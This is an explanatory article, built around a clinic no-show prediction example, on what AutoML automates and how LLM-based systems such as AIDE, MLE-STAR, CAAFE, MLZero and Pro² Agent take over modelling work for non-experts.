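# Can large language models replace AutoML and open machine learning to non-experts?

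## What does AutoML automate, and what does it still ask of its user?

Machine learning makes predictions by fitting a program, called a model, to past cases with known outcomes. Banks use it to score loan applications, and hospitals use it to screen images. Building a good model takes many decisions, and for most of the field's history only people trained in statistics and programming could make them well. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes some of those decisions. It searches a set of models and settings that its designers chose and returns the combination that predicts best on the user's data. Barbon Junior, Jarrar and colleagues describe its aim in *Are Large Language Models the New Interface for Data Pipelines?* (2024) as making machine learning more accessible to non-experts. These non-experts have no training in machine learning but may know the subject of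 the data very well.

Large language models such as ChatGPT, which produce text and code from plain-language requests, can now write and run a complete program for building a machine-learning model. Whether this lowers the expertise a person needs depends a good deal on what AutoML had already automated and what it had left to the user.

### From a spreadsheet to a prediction

Suppose a clinic manager has a spreadsheet of 5,000 past appointments and wants to predict which patients will miss their visits. Each row is one appointment, with columns for the booking date, the date and hour of the visit, the patient's age and distance from the clinic, the doctor, whether a reminder was sent, and whether the patient came. Most AutoML tools focus on data arranged in rows and columns like this, called tabular data. Patients missed 600 of the appointments, or 12%.

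Before any software runs, the manager has to turn her goal into a specific prediction task. Predicting no-shows two days ahead would let a receptionist phone the twenty patients most likely to miss their appointments. Predicting them a month ahead would let the clinic double-book, but she would have less information to go on, and a mistake would put two patients in one slot instead of wasting a phone call.

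Next she needs a target, the column that the model is to predict, and a metric, a number that measures how well it predicts. Someone has to decide whether a visit that the patient cancels an hour beforehand counts as missed. Accuracy, the most obvious metric, is the share of predictions that are right. It is nearly useless here because a rule that predicts every patient will turn up is 88% accurate but identifies no missed visits. That rule is still useful as a baseline, a simple model or rule that a new model must beat to be worth having. Precision and recall suit the clinic better. Precision is the share of flagged patients who do miss their visit, and recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of missed visits that the model flags. Flagging more patients usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off in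 one number. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.12 at the clinic.

A model can memorise the rows it trains on, so its score on those rows is a poor guide to its performance on new cases. Modellers therefore split the data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing between them, and a test set for one final estimate of performance after all choices are made. The validation set cannot give a fair final estimate because, if the manager compares a thousand candidate models on it, some will do well by luck, and the winner is likely to be one of them. She might set aside the latest 1,000 appointments as a test set and develop the model on the other 4,000.

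A single validation set of 800 rows would contain only about a hundred missed visits, too few for a stable estimate. K-fold cross-validation uses all 4,000 rows for validation by splitting them into K equal parts, or folds. With K = 5, the modeller trains on four folds (3,200 rows), scores the model on the fifth (800 rows), repeats this until each fold has been used once for validation, and averages the five scores. Each candidate must therefore be trained five times.

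Next, the manager cleans the data. She finds that staff have recorded a missed visit in three different ways and that some rows are test entries. In feature building, she derives more informative columns, such as the number of days between booking and visit, or the number of visits the patient had missed before. She then chooses a model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and tunes it by choosing its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. After she evaluates the model on the test set, somebody connects it to the booking system and monitors whether its predictions stay good. The whole program from raw data to predictions is called a pipeline.

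Data leakage can ruin all of this without any sign of trouble. It happens when a model is developed with information that will be missing in use, which makes its measured performance too high. Suppose the spreadsheet has a column for follow-up calls, which staff fill in after a patient misses an appointment, and it has entries for 420 of the 600 missed visits and no others. In development, a model that uses this column will catch at least 70% of missed visits with no false alarms. But two days before an appointment, the column is empty for everyone, so the model will flag hardly anyone. Cross-validation and the test set don't reveal the problem because the column is in every part of the data. The result is a silent failure, in which the pipeline runs and reports a good score but is wrong.

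### The problem that AutoML solves

AutoML's core is a precise optimisation problem, and the precision helps in seeing what lies outside it. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave it a name, combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, and wrote it essentially as follows:

$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda_A} \ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(A_\lambda, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

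Here 𝒜 is the list of available learning algorithms, and Λ_A is the set of hyperparameter settings that algorithm A allows. The loss ℒ measures the error on the i-th validation fold after A trains on the other folds with settings λ. The goal is to find the algorithm and settings that together give the smallest average validation error over the K folds.

The search is awkward because each candidate can require up to K trainings, some settings are numbers and others are categories, and many apply to only one algorithm. Thornton and colleagues dealt with the last difficulty by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree from which the others branch. They then applied Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings, uses it to pick a promising candidate, measures that candidate's real loss, updates the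 model, and repeats until time runs out. One of the two optimisers they tried, SMAC, scores a new candidate one fold at a time and drops it as soon as it falls behind the best so far. It also picks every second candidate at random, in case the model is misleading. Their system, Auto-WEKA, covered 39 classification algorithms from WEKA, a free machine learning package, and on 21 datasets it often did much better than standard selection methods. Thornton and colleagues hoped it would help non-expert users.

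In the formula, the optimiser chooses only A and λ, and takes the loss, the target, the rows, the columns and the folds as given. If the clinic's follow-up column is in the table, it lowers the validation loss, so the search will favour the models that exploit it most, and a better optimiser will, if anything, make this worse.

*AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) argues that searches like Auto-WEKA's spend much of their computing time on settings that no reasonable data scientist would consider. AutoGluon, the Amazon tool it presents, uses the same time to train a short, fixed list of models and combine them into an ensemble, a set of models whose joint prediction is usually better than any member's. Its users need three lines of code: one to load the software, one to name the data file and the column to predict, and one to ask for predictions.

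AutoGluon handles the clinic's data roughly as follows. It first infers the type of problem from the label column, sorts the other columns into numbers, categories, text and dates, and converts them into a form the models can use. It puts missing categorical values in their own category, "Unknown", because the fact that a value is missing may be informative. It then trains neural networks, several kinds of decision-tree ensemble and a nearest-neighbour method in a set order, with reliable models before those that need more computation and are less reliable, so that even a short run produces a usable model. With five folds, it trains five copies of each model, each on a different four-fifths of the rows, and each copy predicts the fold it did not train on. Together, these out-of-fold predictions cover every row.

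The next step is stacking, in which a second layer of the same model types trains on the original columns plus the first layer's out-of-fold predictions. The second layer can learn, for example, that the neural network tends to be wrong about elderly patients. The predictions must be out-of-fold because, if the first layer predicted rows it had already memorised, the second layer would learn to rely most on the models that memorise most. A final step combines the second-layer models, using weights that suit the validation data. Given enough time, AutoGluon repeats the whole procedure on new random folds and averages the results. In terms of the formula above, the algorithms and their settings are now constants, and the software optimises only the combination weights. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of AutoML systems, singles out AutoGluon as the system that does no pipeline search or hyperparameter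 tuning, although users can switch tuning on.

Erickson and colleagues compared six systems on 50 datasets and found AutoGluon faster and much more accurate than the others. In two popular competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions, it beat 99% of the participants after four hours of training on the raw data. The approach is still in use. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) applied AutoGluon to data from heavy trucks and describes the same emphasis on ensembles. But in a Kaggle competition the organisers have already posed the question, chosen the metric and set the test cases aside, so these results show that software can match most skilled people on the work that follows.

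The clinic's spreadsheet has had no such treatment. AutoGluon counts each distinct text value in the label column as a class, so if the outcomes read "attended", "no-show", "NS", "did not attend" and "cancelled", the manager gets a five-way classifier in which three classes mean the same thing. AutoGluon also assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. Twelve visits by the same patient are not independent, and a random split will scatter them over several folds, so a model may score well by recognising the patient.

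The table sets out the division of labour for a typical AutoML tool.

| Step | What the software does | What stays with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Nothing | Deciding which decision the prediction serves, and how far ahead |
| Target and metric | Infers the type of problem; offers a list of metrics | Defining a missed visit; matching the metric to the cost of mistakes |
| Splitting | Makes random folds | Holding out later months; keeping one patient's visits together |
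| Cleaning | Handles missing values and formats | Merging inconsistent codes; removing bad records |
| Features | Converts dates, categories and text | Adding columns from knowledge of the clinic; removing those that staff fill in afterwards |
| Model choice | Nearly all of it | At most, narrowing the list |
| Tuning | Nearly all of it | Setting a time limit |
| Evaluation | Reports scores | Checking that the test cases resemble real use |
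| Use | On some commercial platforms, deployment and monitoring | Acting on predictions; deciding when to stop |

Users' accounts of their work match the table. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, asked 16 users how they divided work between themselves and the software. The users spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. Everyone who tuned hyperparameters left that to the software, but nobody used it to collect data or to translate a business need into something a model could optimise.

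### What happened when non-experts tried

In the best-known early trial, two physicians with no experience of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, used AutoML to classify medical images. *Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reports that they uploaded five public image sets (retinal photographs, retinal scans, skin lesions, and chest X-rays of children and of adults) to Google Cloud AutoML, which designs and trains a neural network without any code from the user. They prepared with ten hours of self-study, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*.

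On images from the same sources, the models separated two classes well, with sensitivity from 73.3% to 97.0% and AUPRC from 0.87 to 1.00. With more classes the results were less consistent, and sensitivity fell as low as 38%. Faes and colleagues judged four of the five models comparable with the best published ones, all except the model for adult chest X-rays, where one image can show several diseases. They based this judgment on published results and gave no confidence intervals, so the comparison is rough. They claimed parity with expert designs only for the more elementary tasks.

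The physicians then tested the skin-lesion model on images from a different collection, in Edinburgh. AUPRC was 0.47, sensitivity 49% and precision 52%, so the model missed about half of the positive cases and about half of its positive calls were wrong. The software had not warned them of this. They found out because a second labelled collection existed and they thought to use it. They reported no such test for the other four models.

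In *Turning the crank for machine learning*, an editorial on the study, Pollard, Chen and colleagues (2019) warned that using these methods without in-depth knowledge can lead to "misleading or outright erroneous results" (quoted in Health Imaging). They added that simple performance scores do not let a practitioner interpret other aspects of how a model was developed.

Later medical studies found better results for non-experts, though with limits. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code built a model from the UK Biobank, a large British research collection. It performed about as well as one that expert engineers had designed for a landmark study, and the clinicians also tested it on patients from elsewhere. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports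 precision and recall of 92.5%, but only on held-out images from its own dataset. All of these doctors started with a settled question and images that other people had collected and labelled. They mostly worked in the rows of the table where the software does nearly everything, while the clinic manager would have to work in the other rows as well.

### A tool for experts

Outside medicine, the evidence comes largely from interviews. Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 users between October 2019 and March 2020. On average, they had ten years of programming experience and five of machine learning. Only two counted as novices, meaning they had no formal training, and one of those was chief technology officer at a machine learning software company. The other, a programme manager in a supply-chain business, is the closest match in the study to the clinic manager.

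That programme manager was enthusiastic because AutoML let business staff use machine learning without "a massive engagement with multiple consultants". But the manager had to correct a heavily imbalanced dataset by hand before the tool gave usable results, and the clinic, with 12% of its visits missed, would be in the same position. The technology officer gained a few percentage points of performance but took longer, sidetracked by the many unfamiliar models the tool displayed.

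The 16 interviewees rated ease of use highest, at an average of 4.4 out of 5, and transparency lowest, at 2.8. Several saw this ease as a danger. When asked whether they would have more confidence in an AutoML model or a handmade one of equal performance, the technology officer answered, "It depends on the person who used Auto-ML." A data scientist at a travel company said the tool there caught leakage only when a column had something like a 99.99% correlation with the target. The clinic's follow-up column would go undetected, since its correlation with missed visits is about 0.82. Experts compensated for such gaps by building a second model manually and comparing the two. Six of the 16 went back to fully manual work for critical projects.

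Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people between May and July 2022 and heard three main complaints. First, users could not adapt the tools. A health organisation in Kenya was building its own system because the commercial one did not support Swahili well, and a researcher whose speech tool transcribed "7 to 9" as "729" could only ask participants to say "7 to 9 in the morning". Second, the tools were opaque. One interviewee recalled a platform that reported only precision, and two described AutoML as a "double black box", a hidden process that produces a hidden model. Third, 13 of the 19 raised privacy concerns. Some companies forbid uploading data to outside servers, and a clinic with patient records may well be in the same position.

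These users worked around the obstacles, but doing so took expertise. An insurance company's engineer checked AutoML's credit scores against those of an older model that the company already trusted, but the clinic manager has no such model. Sun and colleagues observed that people with less machine learning knowledge relied on whatever the platform offered and were less likely to devise workarounds, and they warned that such people might trust the results too much. That warning is more a concern than a finding, since everyone in their sample had at least two years' experience of machine learning.

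This suggests that AutoML became a tool for experts. It automated the steps that experts find tedious and left the ones that need judgement, so people who already had that judgement gained most. They valued it more for speed than for better models, and often reserved it for prototypes or quick baselines. Researchers came to describe it this way too. Tornede, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models*, write that AutoML democratises machine learning by supporting data scientists, who have far more expertise than clinic managers. Xin and colleagues concluded that complete automation was neither realistic nor desirable, and proposed dropping the name "Auto-ML".

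Selection bias weakens this case. Both interview studies recruited people who already used AutoML at work, many of them through the researchers' own contacts, so neither could have found a shop owner who built a decent sales forecast, or one who tried and gave up. The medical studies do show people without training building models they could not otherwise have made. Still, it seems unlikely that a large population of successful amateurs escaped notice. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022), a survey of industrial use, highlights a report on small and medium-sized firms that lists a lack of expertise and of money to hire data scientists among the obstacles to adopting AutoML. If AutoML had made expertise unnecessary, a lack of it would hardly have been an obstacle. The report also suggests that firms may struggle even to identify a use for the technology, which is a difficulty with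 the framing step.

Some of the knowledge that the missing steps require is technical, such as why random cross-validation folds give misleading results when the same patients appear more than once, but much of it is not. The clinic manager knows that staff fill in the follow-up column after a missed visit, but she has no reason to think this matters, and no step in a standard AutoML tool prompts her to mention it. If that is the main gap, a language model that can talk with her might close it, which is part of the appeal of putting one in front of AutoML. Conversation alone will not be enough if the gap is mainly technical.

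### Three tests of democratisation

People who disagree about whether AutoML has succeeded are often measuring different things, so it helps to split "democratisation" into three tests.

Reach measures whether more people get a model that runs on new cases and that they would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. Interviews with existing users cannot settle this. Measuring it requires counting everyone who starts with a problem and some data, including those who never get a working model.

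The test of quality is whether a non-expert's model comes close to what an expert would get from the same data. The two models have to be compared on cases that weren't used in development, preferably from a later period or another place. Both people should also start from the raw records, because if they are given a clean table and a fixed metric, the comparison covers only model choice and tuning, where AutoML was already strong in 2020.

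The judgement test checks whether the model's owner can tell if the model should be relied on. One could give people sound and flawed models with equally good scores and see whether they treat them differently. The clinic manager would pass if she became suspicious of a model that catches 70% of missed visits with no false alarms and checked which column it was using.

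## How can a language model take over the work of an AutoML system?

A language model can do as little as fill in an AutoML tool's settings, or as much as make the predictions itself. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that replaces the least of the AutoML system.

| Arrangement | What the language model produces | What chooses between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Settings for an AutoML tool | The AutoML tool |
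| Component | One ingredient, such as a new column | Ordinary training and validation |
| Orchestrator | Code that prepares the data and runs an AutoML library | Mostly the library |
| Author | Whole modelling programs, one after another | A search that compares the programs' validation scores |
| Direct predictor | The predictions | Nothing, since there is only one candidate |

Published systems often combine several of these approaches. Replacing more of the software does not necessarily replace more of the expertise. With AutoML, the clinic manager still had to decide what counts as a missed visit, keep each patient's visits together, and remove columns that staff fill in afterwards. She may have to do the same with a system from any row of the table.

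### The translator

AutoML tools take instructions in statistics and code. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls for more human-centred AutoML, describes how this is hard for domain experts, who may understand well how to judge a model but be unable to write the metric as a formula. A language model can translate for them. When a manager types "tell me which patients won't turn up", the model calls AutoGluon with the outcome column as the label and a metric it has chosen.

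Researchers built early translators in 2023, and two unrelated teams called theirs AutoML-GPT. Zhang and colleagues' version took a description of the data and the task and worked out a training procedure in text. Tornede and colleagues point out that it never scored a pipeline, because the language model only simulated the process. Tsai, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML-GPT*, connected their version to real tools. One language model planned the work and talked to the user, while another read the tools' documentation, wrote code and ran it. The system followed instructions to explore the dataset, process it, select a model and tune the parameters, in that order. On nine tabular datasets from Kaggle, it submitted one model each time and ranked competitively with AutoML tools that had up to eight hours of training. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to better data preparation, though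 they ran no experiment to separate that from other causes.

A year later, Luo, Nong and colleagues (2024) built *AutoM3L* so that users working with a mix of tables, text and images wouldn't have to face AutoGluon's steep learning curve. It splits the work into five modules. A language model first identifies the type of data in each column, then drops columns that look irrelevant and fills in missing values. For each type of data, the system finds the five models in its catalogue whose descriptions best match the request, and the language model picks one. It then writes the code that joins the chosen models together and proposes which hyperparameters to tune and over what ranges. Ray Tune, a conventional tuning tool, runs the search. Users can guide most of this in plain language, for instance by asking for a model that runs on an ordinary processor.

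Even dropping columns probably wouldn't have helped the clinic, because the language model judges columns by their names, their types and the task description, and a column named "follow-up call" looks highly relevant to attendance.

Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, raise the main objection to translators. Users still have to understand terms such as model selection, data preprocessing and evaluation metric to direct Zhang and colleagues' AutoML-GPT. They need the vocabulary that the system is meant to save them from learning, which Yao and colleagues call a "circular dependency". If the clinic manager asks for "the most accurate model", a faithful translation sets the metric to accuracy, on which a model that flags nobody scores 88%.

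Tornede and colleagues suggest addressing this with a chatbot that asks questions until it can choose a metric. The manager can say how bad a wasted phone call is compared with an empty slot without knowing any statistics. The objection therefore applies more to systems that wait for instructions than to language models in general. But Tornede and colleagues also warn that a chatbot may configure the tool wrongly, and a user who could not have chosen the metric would struggle to notice the mistake.

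### The component

A language model can supply one part of an AutoML system, such as a network design or hyperparameter ranges, which ordinary search then evaluates. Tornede and colleagues describe an early system for designing neural networks. It asked GPT-4 for a design, measured how well the network performed, reported the score and asked for a better design, until a stopping rule ended the run. AutoM3L follows the same pattern when it passes hyperparameter ranges to Ray Tune.

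Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, used a language model to build features, a job that AutoML had largely left to people. Their system, CAAFE, sends the model the user's description of the dataset, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten random rows. The model returns code that adds a column (or drops one), with a comment on why the column should help. CAAFE runs the code, fits a classifier with and without the change on ten random validation splits, and keeps the change only if accuracy and ROC AUC go up on average. (ROC AUC measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; guessing scores 0.5.) If the code crashes, CAAFE sends the error message back to the model. The cycle runs ten times. The classifier is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, meaning one pretrained on many tables so that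 it can predict on a new one without further training.

With GPT-4, CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 small datasets and raised the mean ROC AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. About three quarters of that gain came from a single dataset of finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the score rose from 0.70 to 0.95. The average gain on the other 13 datasets was under 0.006. The tic-tac-toe dataset's description included the rule that a player wins with three in a row, and GPT-4 wrote code that checks the rows of the board. Hollmann and colleagues had reduced this dataset's training examples because TabPFN solved it perfectly with all of them. The large gain therefore came where the description supplied a rule that TabPFN could not fully learn from the remaining examples.

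For the clinic, the manager might write that patients who have missed a visit before tend to miss again. CAAFE would turn this into a column that counts earlier missed visits, test it and probably keep it. This adds her knowledge to the model without requiring her to know statistics. However, the prompt includes ten rows of patient records, which the clinic may not be allowed to send. The test also checks only whether a column improves the model, not why, so a column built from the follow-up calls would pass as easily as one built from past attendance.

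Researchers still use this division of labour. In *ConflictGuide* (2026), a language model writes candidate replacements for one part of an existing neural network, and a fixed program trains each candidate and computes its metrics, with no scoring by a language model.

### The orchestrator

An orchestrator handles everything except the modelling, which it leaves to an AutoML library. Most orchestrators are agents, which are language models that write code, run it and use the result to choose the next step.

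MLZero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is an Amazon system that takes a folder of files and, optionally, a sentence of instruction. It divides the work among nine agents. Some of them read the files, infer the task and choose a suitable library. The system then retrieves condensed tutorials for that library, because language models often get library details wrong or rely on outdated versions. One agent writes the program and another runs it. If the run fails, an error analyser summarises what went wrong and suggests a fix for the next attempt. The loop ends at the first successful run or a preset limit, so MLZero leaves any search for a better model to the library.

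The manager would put her spreadsheet in a folder with the sentence "predict which patients miss their visits". An agent that reads the outcome column could see that "NS" and "no-show" mean the same thing and merge them before AutoGluon starts, a cleaning step that AutoML had left to her. It would also have to decide how to classify "cancelled". The clinic should make that choice, but the agent will make it unless she mentions it.

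Lapin, Hromov and colleagues (2025), in *LightAutoDS-Tab*, object that a system built on one library inherits that library's weaknesses. Their system uses a router to choose between two routes. On the first, agents plan, write, check and improve a pipeline with standard machine learning packages. On the second, the language model only reads a few key settings out of the task description and passes them to one of two AutoML tools, LightAutoML or FEDOT. Lapin and colleagues limited the model's role on this route because even advanced models could not consistently produce working code for AutoML solutions, despite repeated rounds of correction. Across eight Kaggle datasets, neither route was always best. The interface shows technical detail in one panel and a plain summary in another, so a clinic manager could at least follow what the system is doing. Lapin and colleagues list better data exploration,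 to lower the risk of data leakage, as future work.

Le, Le and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest criticism of orchestrators in *iML*. They describe MLZero as an intelligent wrapper around AutoGluon, which runs reliably but can do nothing that AutoGluon can't. Fang and colleagues partly concede this, since many of the Kaggle tasks they tested were beyond the libraries MLZero had. In iML, agents write the pipeline themselves. They profile the data by running code on it, then write separate modules for preparation and modelling, with a written contract specifying what the first must pass to the second. The system runs the preparation code and checks its output against the contract before joining the two modules. It tries conventional models, pretrained models and custom neural networks. When Le and colleagues removed much of the detail from the task descriptions, iML still succeeded 70% of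 the time, which is encouraging for users who describe their problem poorly.

The complaint matters less to the clinic, because AutoGluon handles a table of 5,000 rows well. But she still gets AutoGluon's random split, unless an agent notices that the same patients appear more than once and changes the split.

### The author: a search over whole programs

An author agent writes the entire pipeline, from loading the file to printing the score, and then keeps rewriting it. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, set out the approach that most later systems build on or react against. Their company, Weco AI, released the first version in April 2024. They treat modelling as one optimisation problem:

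$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \ h(m)$$

Here ℳ is the set of all possible programs, m is one of them, and h(m) is the validation score that m reports when it runs. The formula closely resembles Auto-WEKA's, but in Auto-WEKA people chose the list of algorithms to search and fixed the folds. A program in ℳ can use any algorithm and build any column. It also makes its own split into training and validation data, so the agent controls how its own programs are evaluated. Two programs may report scores on different splits, which makes their scores hard to compare.

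AIDE stores every program it writes as a node in a tree, with its score or its error message, and proceeds as follows.

1. Draft. The language model writes a short plan and a complete program from scratch. AIDE runs the program, records the result and repeats this until it has a preset number of drafts.
2. Choose. AIDE then decides at random whether to repair a broken program or improve a working one.
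3. Debug. To repair, AIDE picks one of the broken programs at the ends of the tree's branches and gives the model its error log. The model must fix the fault while keeping the overall approach. If no broken program is eligible, AIDE improves a working one.
4. Improve. AIDE takes the working program with the best score and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score has a known cause. If nothing works yet, it asks for another draft.
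5. Repeat and return. Each new program joins the tree below its parent. When the steps run out, AIDE returns the program with the highest h(m).

*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which ran AIDE for 30 nodes at a time, describes the choice as random. Jiang and colleagues say more simply that AIDE debugs whenever an eligible broken program remains. *ConflictGuide* reuses AIDE's search and keeps AIDE's debugging probability of 0.5 and maximum debugging depth of 3. Because of the depth limit, AIDE gives up on a branch that stays broken after a few repairs.

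Jiang and colleagues also limited what the language model reads at each step. Other agents add every past action and output to the prompt, which grows until it no longer fits in the model's context window. AIDE sends the model the program it is working on, a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and a short preview of the data with the number of rows and the column names.

Suppose AIDE makes three drafts for the clinic. A simple model that uses only what staff know before the visit has an AUPRC of 0.28. A decision-tree ensemble on the same columns crashes on a badly formatted date. Another ensemble, which uses every column in the spreadsheet, scores 0.80. AIDE repairs the crashed program, which then scores 0.35, the best result so far using only what staff know before the visit. But AIDE bases every later improvement on the program that scored 0.80, whose advantage comes from the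 follow-up column. The preview gives the language model that column's name but not when staff fill it in.

Tree search made a large difference for the models of 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 7.6% of the easier competitions in MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests, and in 36.4% when run with AIDE. The method's weakness is that its search is greedy. AIDE always improves the best solution so far, so it can keep refining a decent approach without exploring a better one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran AIDE on seven AI research tasks, and AIDE was ahead of human experts within the first six hours. With more time the experts caught up, and on one programming task AIDE kept making similar local patches instead of trying a new strategy.

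Later systems relax the tree structure. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLEvolve* that a success in one of AIDE's branches does not help the others. In their system, a branch that has stopped improving can draw on the best programs from elsewhere in the search, and when the whole search stalls, the system merges ideas from several branches into a new starting point. It explores widely at first and gradually concentrates on the strongest programs. It also stores its attempts and their results, so the agent can look up relevant ones before planning the next.

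### Looking things up and changing one part at a time

In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) attribute another weakness of AIDE to the language model's reliance on memory, which tends to favor familiar methods. AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a network from 2015, for image tasks. Language models also proposed logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, even for a competition on classifying toxic comments.

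MLE-STAR begins by searching the web for models that do well on similar tasks, along with example code. It writes and scores a program for each model it retrieves (four in the experiments). It then takes the best program and tries merging in the others one at a time by averaging their predictions, stopping when the validation score no longer improves.

MLE-STAR then refines the program in two nested loops. The outer loop finds the part that matters most through an ablation study, in which the agent alters or disables one part at a time and measures how much the score changes. The inner loop rewrites only that part, trying several plans and using the scores of earlier plans to write each new one. MLE-STAR keeps the best version if it beats the current program, and the outer loop moves on to another part. In the experiments, the outer loop ran four times, with up to four inner attempts each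 time, for a maximum of 16 attempts. Finally, MLE-STAR tries several ways of combining the programs from parallel runs.

On the easier MLE-bench competitions, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of cases, compared with 25.8% for AIDE using the same language model. Without the final combining step, MLE-STAR still reached 37.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from the search and the targeted rewriting. Le and colleagues criticise MLE-STAR for changing the whole script at once. This criticism seems odd because MLE-STAR is designed to change one block at a time, although the blocks are still parts of a single long script.

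For non-experts, the most useful part of MLE-STAR may be its checks. A data usage checker compares the program with the task description and looks for files that the program ignores. In one materials competition, the language model had loaded the main table but not the files describing each crystal's geometry. Before the program runs, a leakage checker reads the data preparation code and rewrites it if it lets information from the test set into training. In one case, the model had filled in missing values with medians computed from the training and test data together.

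Nam and colleagues report that without the leakage checker, refinement on a Kaggle practice task about passengers on a fictional spaceship raised validation accuracy from 0.819 to 0.868 but lowered test accuracy from 0.803 to 0.734. The language model had built new columns from the answer it was supposed to predict. The failure was silent, and the search made it worse because every gain on the validation data looked like progress.

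A checker of this kind would catch a clinic program that included the visit it was predicting in its count of each patient's missed visits. It would not flag the follow-up column, because the code that uses the column is correct. The fault lies in the clinic's routine, which the script does not describe.

### Pro² Agent and its list of suspected problems

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), at Google and Johns Hopkins University, argue in *Pro2 Agent* that systems like AIDE get stuck because they record which code scored well but never work out why the task is hard. Their search system, Pro² Agent, instead keeps a list of suspected problems, with the evidence for each. Under each problem it lists candidate solutions, each with a belief score b between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to help.

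To fill in the list, the agent runs small diagnostic scripts on the data, estimates how much time and memory the full dataset will need, and searches the web and the research literature for remedies. It also builds a baseline program, the version that later changes must beat. Each candidate solution becomes a hypothesis with a specific code change and a target for how much the score should rise. The agent tests the hypothesis with the highest priority:

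$$\text{priority} = \frac{b}{N+1}$$

N is the number of times the agent has already worked on the same problem. Suppose its list for the clinic has three suspected problems and four candidate solutions. The program may be ignoring the patients' history, so the agent could add a count of earlier missed visits (b = 0.8) or the time since the last visit (b = 0.7). Missed visits are rare, so it could give them extra weight in training (b = 0.6). Attendance may also have changed over time, so it could train on recent months only (b = 0.3). To keep the arithmetic simple, the table keeps the beliefs in untested solutions fixed.

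| Round | Earlier missed visits (history) | Time since last visit (history) | Extra weight (rarity) | Recent months (change) | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.80 | 0.7 / 1 = 0.70 | 0.6 / 1 = 0.60 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | Earlier missed visits |
| 2 | done | 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 | 0.6 / 1 = 0.60 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | Extra weight |
| 3 | done | 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 | done | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | Time since last visit |
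| 4 | done | done | done | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | Recent months |

Going by belief alone, the agent would have moved straight from one idea about patients' history to the other. The division makes it look at a different problem first. Chen and colleagues present this as a penalty on repeated failures, but N also goes up after successes, so a problem whose first remedy worked loses priority too.

For each test, the agent copies the best program so far and makes one change, because if it made two, it couldn't tell which one had improved the score. But two changes that only work together will each fail alone. A reviewer agent compares the versions and sends the work back if anything else differs, unless the change requires it, as when a new network needs a new learning rate. If the score rises by at least the target, the agent keeps the change and raises b. Otherwise it restores the old version and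 lowers b. Either way, it reconsiders its beliefs about the untested solutions.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent's run in a competition to predict a molecule's chemical identifier from its drawing. The agent suspected that shrinking the images destroyed fine detail and that the model was producing chemically impossible identifiers. Cropping the empty margins and using larger images cut the validation error from above 15 to 4.61. The agent then judged the image problem largely solved and turned to the identifiers. Restricting the output to chemically valid molecules cut the error to 1.73, and the final score of 1.89 on the hidden test set was good enough for a bronze medal.

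After this phase, the agent tunes learning rates, batch sizes and ensemble weights in a separate tree search. The reviewer now blocks any change to the model, the algorithm or the data, and the search deducts points for long running times.

Chen and colleagues call their belief updates deliberately simple. The agent judges a change by whether one measured gain reaches the target. This would matter at the clinic because, with about a hundred missed visits in a validation set, a small gain may be due to chance. The researchers mention repeated measurements as a possible extension.

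Pro² Agent also has a separate service grade the program's predictions, and the agent's code cannot read the validation answers. This should prevent what happened to MLE-STAR on the spaceship task. The agent could still use the follow-up column, because it is in the input rows. The list of suspected problems is unlikely to catch this leak, which raises the score, because the list only collects whatever keeps the score low.

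Scoring the model in real use would expose the column at once. *AgentX* (2026) reports on agents that improve the recommendation system of the Chinese video app Kuaishou and judge their changes by live A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch. The clinic can't run experiments on that scale, but it could record the model's predictions for a month without acting on them, then compare them with who came.

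### Do agents still need the scaffold?

Developers call the software around the language model (the tree, the checkers, the list of problems) a scaffold. Many people now build machine learning models without one. They use a general coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which runs from the command line, reads and edits files, runs programs and picks its own next step. The clinic manager would give it her spreadsheet and describe what she wants, and it would go through much the same cycle of drafting, repairing and improving.

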